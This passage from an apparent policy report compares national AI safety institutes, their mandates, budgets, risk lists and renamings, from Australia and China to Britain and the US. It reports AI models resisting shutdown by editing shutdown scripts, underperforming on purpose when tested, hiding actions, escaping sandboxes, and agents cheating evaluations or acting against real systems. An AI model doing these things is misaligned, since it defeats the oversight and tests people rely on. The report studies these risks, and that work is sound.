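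"Safety" has kept its everyday meaning. According to Weatherall, Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, told the July forum that the institute she heads would work on both frontier risks and the immediate harms to marginalised people. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and four other ministers, also uses "AI safety" for consumer measures, with a particular focus on young people.

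When he opened the institute, Charlton argued in *Speech to AFR AI Summit* that people who distrust AI will oppose the industry, so safety measures help it grow. He cited a survey of 47 countries in which only 30% of Australians thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

### Testing and research so far

Charlton said in July that the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He didn't name the models, say whether any were unreleased, or give results. The institute's partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, and CSIRO, the national science agency.

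Much of the Australian institute's expertise comes from other organisations. Some staff have worked at the British institute or Google DeepMind, and agreements signed in May with the British and Canadian institutes give Australia access to their testing methods. The minister Narayan signed for Britain, according to Ayres and Charlton in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. Borrowing methods is sensible for a body with this budget, but it makes the Australian tests less valuable as an independent check.

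The joint international tests on the institute's page are weak evidence of its own abilities, because Australia took part in them before the institute existed. For these tests, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources relied on researchers at CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, the University of New South Wales and two private companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs.

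Two research projects clarify what the institute means by frontier safety. The first, with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body, studies what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compares this to traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. A company's purchasing agent might accept a false claim from a supplier's agent and pass it to a third agent, without anyone being able to see the whole chain. The researchers are also studying how malicious instructions spread through such a network, and want to give testers and policymakers a framework for these risks.

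CSIRO leads the second project, which studies how people can oversee capable AI systems and verify what they do when there is too much to check by hand. The institute and British partners support the work, and Charlton expected results by the end of 2026. He argued that unaligned systems should stay out of critical infrastructure, just as aircraft can't fly without an airworthiness certificate. Unlike an aviation authority, which can ground a plane, the institute has no power to block the use of any AI system.

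### The plan for compulsory standards

When the government announced the institute, Charlton warned that "any rules that we put in place today will unquestionably be out of date" within six to twelve months. Less than a year later, he was helping to prepare rules, and on 15 July 2026 the government created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to design and legislate national standards. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, its work also covers copyright and data centres' use of energy and water.

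Charlton answered his own objection in an October speech, reported in iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). The law would set standards for how a company manages risk, and leave the company to find, test and document the risks of its own models. Governments already regulate workplace safety and banks this way. Such rules should stay useful longer than a fixed list of dangers. But a company can have excellent paperwork and still miss a serious danger, so somebody has to examine the models too.

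The November plan would require frontier AI companies to report incidents, allow independent evaluations, maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and adapt when the standards change, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's analysis, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by its model.

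Accounts of the institute's role differ. Piper Alderman describes it as providing technical expertise and oversight while the new regulator enforces the rules. But according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments itself. If they are right, its position would change considerably, because developers would have to let it examine their models or face penalties, though it still could not impose the penalties itself.

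It would then need many more testers. Speaking of the qualified people needed, the head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body that publishes Information Age, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. It has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or decided how far regulators may use a company's own reports against that company.

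### The other five

**Japan** mainly uses its institute to help companies apply AI responsibly. In September 2024 the institute published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, for businesses that develop or provide systems based on language models. The guide has ten headings: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. Some cover serious misuse, but loss of control is not one of the ten. A companion guide explains how to organise red-teaming.

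**Singapore** specialises in languages and cultures that American developers may neglect. In late 2024 its technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a red-teaming challenge with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. Participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models, in English and in their own languages. Singapore is also interested in frontier risks. It hosted the conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025, a list of research priorities by scientists from several countries, including the United States and China. One of the list's three main areas was controlling advanced systems after release.

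**South Korea** gave its institute a wide remit from the start. In its launch announcement, the science ministry named AI's own limitations, human misuse of it and possible loss of control over it. South Korea is the only one of the six countries to have written its institute into statute.

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property and maintain trust in AI. The institute's tasks are to analyse risks, study safety policy, develop evaluation methods, work on safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries and help make AI systems safe. The government may pay for this work.

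The act gives the institute no powers over companies. The strongest duties fall on developers of very large models, which an accompanying decree defines partly by a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling incidents and report to the minister. The ministry, not the institute, can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The institute's legal basis therefore helps it survive more than it helps it gain access to models. The act allows a minister to run the institute but doesn't require it. Dropping "safety" from the institute's statutory name would probably take an amendment, whereas the American and British governments renamed their institutes without one.

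**Canada's** institute mainly organises and funds research. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, supports projects by independent scientists, while the National Research Council works on the government's priorities. The subjects range from AI-generated disinformation to alignment, and Canada also helps fund the Alignment Project, a British-led programme of research grants. Canada therefore treats loss of control as part of "safety", but more as a research subject than as something the institute checks for before a model's release.

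**India** planned its institute as a hub that shares work among universities and other partners. Its projects have covered detecting deepfakes, reducing bias, protecting privacy and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. Indian ministers have stressed tools suited to the country's languages and social conditions. This is a reasonable priority for a government with a small safety budget and very many AI users, but it makes catastrophic risk a minor part of the programme.

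### Two kinds of safety test

Australia's alignment project with CSIRO and the multilingual exercise led by Singapore and Japan both count as AI safety work, but they test for different faults, so a model could pass one and fail the other.

The main worry behind the multilingual exercise was that a model might refuse to help with a crime in English but agree in Malay or Japanese. A person who knows the language can recognise the failure by reading the answer, and the developer can fix it with more safety training in that language.

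CSIRO is studying cases where people can't judge an AI system's work just by reading its answer. Suppose a system rewrites the software that runs a power grid. The request is harmless and the system reports that everything works, but no engineer has time to check all the code. The engineers need another way to tell whether the system did what they intended or took a shortcut.

The chess-playing model in Charlton's speech shows why the first test can't replace the second. It might have refused every harmful request in every language and still hacked the game, because a request to win at chess is harmless. Conversely, a model that always did what its user intended would never cheat at chess, but it would help a fraudster who asked in Malay.

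This comparison slightly overstates the division between the countries. Singapore also led a strand of the network's agent exercise, which included attacks through hidden instructions. In its project with the Gradient Institute, Australia studies what happens when an agent deceived by a similar attack passes the instructions on to others.

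## China

China has no single AI safety institute. A network of universities and research bodies represents the country to the institutes abroad, while the internet regulator and a standards committee decide which AI risks go into the main official documents. Those documents now describe loss of control in detail, a risk that the American centre's remit leaves out. They also cover censorship, economic development and complaints about export controls.

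### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Eight organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, during the Paris summit. They were Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three AI research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and two research institutes attached to the industry ministry. The full list is in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

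The organisers seem to have been addressing a foreign audience. The official list of events around the summit called the association "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and its website was only in English, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, found few references to the association in Chinese.

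The organisation's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but its English name puts safety before development and uses "association" instead of "network". The theme of its event at the summit was "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", according to the Institute for AI International Governance, which helped organise the event.

The association is close to the state but is not a government agency. Most of its members are public institutions, and it claims to represent China, which it could hardly do without official approval. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, which originally looked for Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes, now calls the association China's official counterpart. But the association is not known to have a budget, testing staff or power over developers. The Beijing Institute for AI Safety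 and Governance, which sounds much more like a safety institute, was not a founding member.

The Chinese association's members run their own research programmes, and DigiChina could not tell whether the new network would affect them. The British institute, by contrast, is a single organisation that runs its own model tests and answers to ministers for its work. France's institute, like the Chinese association, groups existing bodies together, but the prime minister's security secretariat leads it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credited the Chinese association with leading experts but predicted it would struggle to turn its ambitions into influence.

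Most of the association's known activities are meetings. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Such contacts matter because China doesn't belong to the international network of institutes. The evaluation work presented at the workshop came from the association's members, and the association is not known to have published any test results of its own.

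The association may also have a rival. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation backed by China would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The workshop shows that the association is still active. But the government's latest AI safety principles name the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably the same body, as a platform for international work, and don't mention the association there.

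### How officials describe catastrophic risk

Those principles are part of the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose Chinese title uses one word that means both safety and security. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version every September since 2024. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote version 3.0 with research institutes and companies, guided by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

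| Version | Main emphasis | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Risks in the technology and its use | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Wider effects, including on jobs and ethics | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI agents and robots | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broken into outside systems |

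TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks". It warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and could develop in ways people can't foresee or control.

The committee cites models that kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. The committee doesn't name the models, but the last example closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

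The committee worries that unskilled people can now order complex cyber-attacks in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules will fail. It adds that an agent with a legitimate task might attack another system without being told to, which would be both a cyber risk and a loss of control.

In version 2.0, the committee also warned about AI models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considered this part of a significant change in the risks covered. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, concludes that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss.

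Catastrophic risks are only part of the framework. Version 3.0 also covers false answers, biased algorithms, leaked personal data and robots that injure people. OhmyNews lists political and social concerns that it says American documents lack, including illegal information that threatens "ideological security", cognitive warfare and damage to cultural diversity. The committee also counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It promises to give development and safety equal weight, but in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority".

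The framework isn't binding, but regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Under version 3.0, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, as an official researcher explained in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The body that represents China among the safety institutes therefore isn't responsible for checking companies.

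The government has more specific rules for agents. In May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

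### What researchers and companies are doing

Chinese researchers sometimes describe the risks in terms that would be familiar at the British institute. At the association's July workshop, the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao named three kinds of frontier risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people's thinking gets worse as they rely on AI. Yao's list is much shorter than the official one and has no separate category for censorship or export controls.

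Yao also presented his team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presented a "safety capability maturity model". Maturity models normally grade how well an organisation manages something, so this one is probably more useful for auditing a developer than for testing whether a particular model can help make a weapon.

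Other members of the association are closer to the government's view. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the two institutes attached to the industry ministry, compared development to a flywheel that needs a core of safety to keep turning well. In this view, safety is a means to sustainable growth. Australian ministers have made a similar argument for their own institute.

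Seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI safety commitments by early 2025, according to Concordia AI (2025), a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Such promises show that companies accept AI safety as a legitimate concern, but not what the companies test for or what result would make them delay a model.

In August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, or closed test environment, at the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This is one of the clearest public examples of a Chinese model escaping its limits. Chinese developers therefore face at least part of the same technical problem as American ones, whatever their government emphasises.

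### Shared risks or shared vocabulary?

Successive versions of the framework are good evidence that the Chinese list has become more like Western ones. In 2024 the committee wrote only that it could not rule out a future loss of control. Two years later it described particular kinds of failure, several of which match tests and incidents that American companies and researchers had made public. This suggests that lists can converge without a shared institution, because officials in different countries read about the same experiments and accidents.

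President Xi Jinping also voiced this concern in July 2026, saying that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 used almost the same words in its framework two months later.

Others have emphasised the differences. OhmyNews argues that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about technology escaping the order of state and society. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, provides some support for this. In September he listed six dangers from AI, reported in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*:

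1. hostile forces using AI-generated content to threaten China's political system and ideology
2. more powerful cyber-attacks
3. leaks of secrets
4. foreign monopolies that hold back other countries' technology
5. disruption to the way society is governed
6. changes in warfare

The security minister's list of six risks does not include loss of control or biological weapons. But a security minister can be expected to start with subversion, cyber-attacks and spying, so the list is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the whole government's.

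The OhmyNews commentary also overstates the contrast. It compares the Chinese framework with risks under discussion in Congress but omits the American centre's duties, which partly concern foreign rivals and foreign regulation. Both governments have written complaints about other countries into documents on AI testing and safety.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. Officials have used the phrase for an AI that seeks power, an agent that misbehaves at work, and weapons knowledge that spreads too widely. Merely counting the phrase in Chinese and British documents would therefore overestimate how much the two governments agree.

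Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Chinese reaction to American calls for slower AI development in September fits his description, because it combined concern about the danger with distrust of a competitor's plan for dealing with it. China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering". A day later, the same ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

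On balance, the lists of risks have become more alike, but there is much less evidence that the priorities have. Adding a risk to a non-binding list commits the government to very little. The mandatory standard for agents will be a better test of priorities, because companies will have to spend money to comply. But a standard that stops agents from misusing passwords would not show that officials are preparing for an AI that tries to escape human control.

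### The dialogue with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he particularly wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two rivals can discuss misuse by terrorists or criminals more easily than limits on their own developers.

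The United States and China announced the dialogue and a separate channel for incidents in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical but use different names for the technology.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
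| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that it "respects the US side's wording". Beijing did not adopt the term, but the difference in wording has little practical effect, since "super intelligence" currently means the same as "artificial intelligence" in American law.

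The Greek news site InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't explain which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would exchange.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* discussed what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings, but might miss a break-in that did no damage but revealed a dangerous ability.

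Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. This could be difficult in the United States, where Trump has revoked Biden's compulsory reporting system.

Triolo also suggested that technical staff at existing safety institutions could run the channel. The American centre would be an obvious candidate, since it already tests models for cyber risks. China's association has the international contacts, but the internet regulator is better placed to demand information from Chinese companies. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

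## The mandates and the risks they name, side by side

On the whole, the institutes' mandates have not converged. Nearly all of them include testing, research and cooperation with other countries, but they did from the start. Since then, Britain and the United States have moved apart on which risks their institutes should look for, and the EU has gained powers that no other institute has. China's official list of AI risks, however, has become more like Western ones. The clearest convergence is in testing methods, which the mandates hardly mention.

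### Twelve bodies in one table

The table covers seven kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, crime, manipulation, bias and other social harm, and foreign AI. "Crime" means fraud, child sexual abuse and similar offences, but not cyber-attacks. "Foreign AI" means other countries' models, where a government treats them as a risk in themselves.

A risk counts as named if a law, a remit document, an official page or a minister's written statement describes it as something the body should study, test for or prevent, even if the wording varies. Speeches and published research don't count. Japan's and India's remits are too general to code, so their entries come from an official testing guide and a list of projects. The American founding list comes from Biden's October 2024 memorandum.

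"None found" means that a risk isn't mentioned, not that the government rejected it. A government may leave out a risk because another agency handles it, because the work is secret, or because nobody thought to list it.

| Body | Parent | Power over developers | Public money | Access to models | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office since July 2026 (the institute's website still gives its former department, DSIT) | None | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary, often before release | Founding: chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, bias. Now: chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control, crime; bias excluded |
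| United States: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Voluntary, before release, under agreements with five developers | Founding: chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control (as "system autonomy"), bias. Now: chemical and biological, cyber, foreign AI |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information, test models, restrict sales and fine | €46.5 million to set up | Legal right once a model is on the market; disputed before that | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, social harm |
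| France: INESIA | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | None | Unclear | Not public | None found |
| Germany: AISI Deutschland | BSI and Federal Network Agency | None | Not settled | Not public | Cyber |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Unclear | Known only from joint tests | Manipulation, bias |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University | None | About A$11 million a year | Known only from joint tests | None found |
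| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | No amount fixed in law | Known only from joint tests | Launch: loss of control. AI Basic Act: none found |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | C$50 million at founding, C$50 million more in 2026 | Undecided at launch | Launch: cyber, manipulation. Now: crime, loss of control |
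| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None yet | About A$30 million over four years | Agreements with unnamed developers | 2025 plan: crime, bias. Now: cyber, crime |
| India: AI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission | None | About ₹20 crore for the whole safety programme | Not public | Manipulation (deepfakes), bias |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Eight research institutions | None | None known | Not public | None found |

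Cyber risk appears most often, in five of the twelve current entries. Only the United States names foreign AI as a risk, and each of the other five risks appears in three entries. No risk appears in as many as half the entries, but much of that reflects omission rather than disagreement.

A blank entry for an institute is weak evidence that its country has not addressed a risk. Singapore's institute has a blank entry, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a provision on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the country's voluntary testing framework, AI Verify.

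Canada has named AI risks in two lists that share no items. *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Khan, 2024) reports that the launch announcement gave disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples. In July 2026, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's web page listed impersonation, fraud and systems that may "hinder human oversight". But both lists are only examples, and the web page may be nearly as old as the announcement, so Canada's view of the risks may not have changed.

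### An overlap calculation for Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have the best pairs of documents to compare. This report calculates the overlap between their lists by dividing the number of risks that both governments named by the number that at least one of them named. Identical lists would score 100%.

| Risk | Britain, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Britain, 2025 | United States, 2026 |
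|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "system autonomy" | Yes, without the term | No |
| Crime | No | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bias and social harm | Yes | Yes, "as appropriate" | Excluded | No |
| Foreign AI | No | No | No | Yes |

In the founding documents, both governments named four risks, and at least one named five:

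4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, or 80%

In the current documents, both name only chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. At least one also names loss of control, crime or foreign AI, which makes five again:

2 ÷ 5 = 0.40, or 40%

The overlap has therefore halved, but much of the fall depends on one coding decision. Biden wrote about "system autonomy", and Kyle about risks "from the models themselves". Neither phrase clearly describes AI that people can't control. If the rule required a clear description, both entries would become "no". The founding overlap would then be 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and the current one 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, a fall of 10 percentage points instead of 40.

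The choice of founding document matters even more. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) quotes the American institute's original aims, which were to support standards for safety, security and testing, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide testing environments. Of the seven risks, these aims touch only on manipulation, through content authentication. If they replaced the memorandum, the founding overlap would be 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and the two countries would seem to have converged.

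The memorandum is the better baseline because Biden wrote it to tell the institute what to test for, while the original aims were too general to guide testing. But the result can reverse depending on which document is the baseline, so it is weak evidence by itself.

The formula also doesn't count risks missing from both lists, so it leaves out one way the lists became more alike, which is that both governments stopped asking for work on bias. If these shared omissions counted as agreement, the two would have agreed on six of the seven risks at founding (86%) and four now (57%), which is still a fall, but a smaller one.

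### Which layers have converged

Britain, the United States and Japan each started with an AI Safety Institute, but of the three, only Japan has kept the name. Canada may also have dropped the word "safety", since Schwab and colleagues call its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. But the institute's own page still used the old name in July 2026, the month Schwab and colleagues finished collecting data. They may have recorded a very recent change, or confused the institute with the international network, whose new name is almost identical.

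*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separating safety from security in Chinese technical writing, cites the new name of Britain's institute as evidence that the two words are not near-synonyms in English. The distinction is useful to engineers, but Britain is an awkward example because its institute addresses mostly the same risks under the new name.

The institutes' written remits had similar main tasks from the start, and newer institutes have made the group more uniform without older ones having to change. Australia, Germany and South Korea all told their institutes to analyse risks and work with other countries, much as Britain had. The United States diverged by adding duties on foreign competition and foreign regulation, which no other body in the table has.

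The institutes' remits have differed in some ways from the start. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* noted that the European and Singaporean bodies had a wider scope than the others and had to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption.

There is little evidence about how the lists of risks have changed outside Britain and the United States. Australia's plan mentioned biased algorithms and fraud, and its institute's page now mentions fraud and cyber threats, but the examples have changed more than the policy. The EU's list is the broadest. It shares several items with the British founding document and differs most from the current American list.

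Almost no institute has power over developers, and this was also true when the institutes were founded. The exception is the EU AI Office, which has become more important since August 2026, when it became able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Australia's planned law could move its institute closer to the EU's position.

The institutes' budgets have also diverged. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for the British institute until 2030, and it now receives about two-thirds of that amount each year. The American centre's regular budget has not grown. Canada has promised more funding, including C$50 million to expand its institute under a new national strategy, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*.

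Testing practices have converged in some ways and diverged in others. The network's members now have joint guidance on how to run and report automated tests, and several use the same British software. Britain and the United States both test unreleased models, and in 2026 both assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2. They differ much more in what they publish, since only Britain still reports on American models.

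The other institutes still have far less access to models than these two. A senior official told The Logic that when Canada's institute opened, the government had not decided which risks it would check for or whether it would ask to see models before release. Shared methods help such an institute test a public model properly, but they don't give it access to unreleased ones.

### Loss of control in remits and in research

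Formal mandates are a poor guide to which institutes work on loss of control. The American centre's duties omit it, but NIST features a post by the centre's researchers about AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Such an agent pursues a score instead of the task its testers intended, and the same fault could be dangerous in a more capable system. Cheating also makes tests less accurate, which is reason enough for a measurement agency to study it. The post shows that the centre studies behaviour relevant to loss of control, but not that it has a programme on the subject.

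The British institute's research goes well beyond Kyle's brief description of the risk. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen events, over ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A government that worried only about terrorists and criminals would still want to know about these events, because the agents could do similar damage without a malicious user.

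Australia's AI Safety Institute doesn't mention loss of control on its page, but it lists research on how advanced systems behave in complex settings and among other agents. Its project with CSIRO on overseeing capable systems is closer to the subject of loss of control. New South Wales is more explicit. According to Schwab and colleagues, state agencies must use its 2026 assessment framework, which covers whether a system resists shutdown and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation.

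South Korea has done the reverse. Its science ministry named loss of control when it launched the institute, but the country's AI Basic Act names no catastrophic risk, as Schwab and colleagues point out. The institute's best-known international work has been about fraud, data leaks and the weaknesses of tests.

In the EU, the work matches the remit more closely, but developers do much of that work. The Code of Practice calls for them to assess the risk of loss of control, and the AI Office has so far mostly questioned them about that risk.

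Governments that do write about loss of control also describe it in very different ways. Schwab and colleagues found four versions:

- The United Arab Emirates' ethics principles say that AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously.
- New South Wales wants limits on self-replication and kill switches that work in real time.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
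- The EU's Code tells developers in some circumstances not to proceed.

No two of these versions share a threshold or trigger. For example, a system that copied itself without hurting anyone could break the New South Wales rule and comply with the Emirati one. Across the twenty jurisdictions, only four provisions call for testing whether people can stop or override a system. Three are from New South Wales and one is from India, and none belongs to a national safety institute.

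### What other comparisons found

Schwab and colleagues' draft is the most detailed comparison of 2026. Five researchers searched official sources in nineteen countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July, and outside experts checked their findings. The researchers sorted 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills by subject. The four subjects were assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search of a country's documents found nothing on a subject, they recorded a "confirmed absence". They treat this as a search result, not as proof that no rule exists, and silence in the table above has much the same meaning.

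They conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Most cover similar subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and only six are binding. Eleven jurisdictions have created an evaluation body, but only the EU AI Office can act on what it finds. These findings match the table's column on powers.

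Schwab and colleagues' results on risks agree only partly with the table. Among provisions on assessing large-scale risks, 21 concern cyber risks, which are also the most common in the table, while loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have 11 each. But fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination, also have 21 provisions, while bias and social harm appear in only three of the table's current entries. This is probably because Schwab and colleagues looked at everything a government had written about general-purpose AI, including rules for courts, banks and websites. A government can be very concerned about discrimination but assign it to bodies other than its safety institute.

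The study describes a single date, so it can show that the institutes are similar but not that they are converging. It also leaves out the United States, China, defence and national security, so it can't measure the gap between the British and American remits, and it misses much of the work that both institutes do. It counts the British institute among "dedicated AI regulators", even though it notes that the institute has no enforcement powers.

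Schwab and colleagues found no common model in Asia either, despite the institutes' shared name. Japan, Singapore and India rely on guidance and voluntary testing, while South Korea has a binding law. They judge South Korea's system to be as different from Japan's and Singapore's as either of those is from the EU's.

Two other works describe a common direction in the changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, argues that governments have moved away from checking for catastrophic risk before release as "the dominant public frame". It cites the renaming of the British and American institutes and the change in the summits' names from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", though it acknowledges that each change had its own cause. The argument is mostly right about public language but would be wrong if applied to the testing itself, since both institutes still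 examine models before release.

In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, published in early 2025, Kore and Dhawan called the British change a "fundamental pivot" towards immediate security. They noted small but telling edits to the British institute's public material. For example, "societal impacts" became "societal resilience", and a reference to "unequal outcomes" disappeared. They also reported fears of a two-tier system in which some institutes cover only security and others keep a broader idea of safety.

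The table supports those fears to some extent, with the United States and Germany at one end and Japan and the EU at the other. Britain doesn't fit this division well. Kore and Dhawan thought its new remit left no room for the long-term effects of AI, but it still includes loss of control.

Rost scores six ways of governing AI against six criteria from political theory, such as accountability and whether anyone can correct the system. The British institute is the only safety institute among the six. The others include American medical device regulation and software used in criminal sentencing. Rost did all the scoring alone and says that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases. The study may help in judging how well the British institute works, but it can't show whether institutes are becoming more alike.

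*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) measures which words occur together in American, European and Chinese texts on AI governance from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" is most closely linked with "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones, and *anquan* with "stability" in the Chinese ones. This suggests that governments associate safety with different ideas. But "privacy" and "employment" are also prominent in the American texts, and neither appears in CAISI's current duties, so a country's general language on AI can differ a lot from its institute's remit.

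The evidence of convergence is better in the laws for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that recur in American state bills and international legislation, including a duty to write and update a safety framework. But the details differ. The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea's strictest duties would not apply to it.

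## What explains the changes of name

Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, four bodies changed their names: the British institute, the American one (twice), the international network and NIST's consortium. Officials gave reasons for some of these changes, and journalists, academics and campaigners have suggested others. The table lists eight explanations. Officials' silence about a reason isn't strong evidence against it, because few ministers would admit to renaming an institute to please a foreign government.

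| Explanation | Have officials given it as a reason? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
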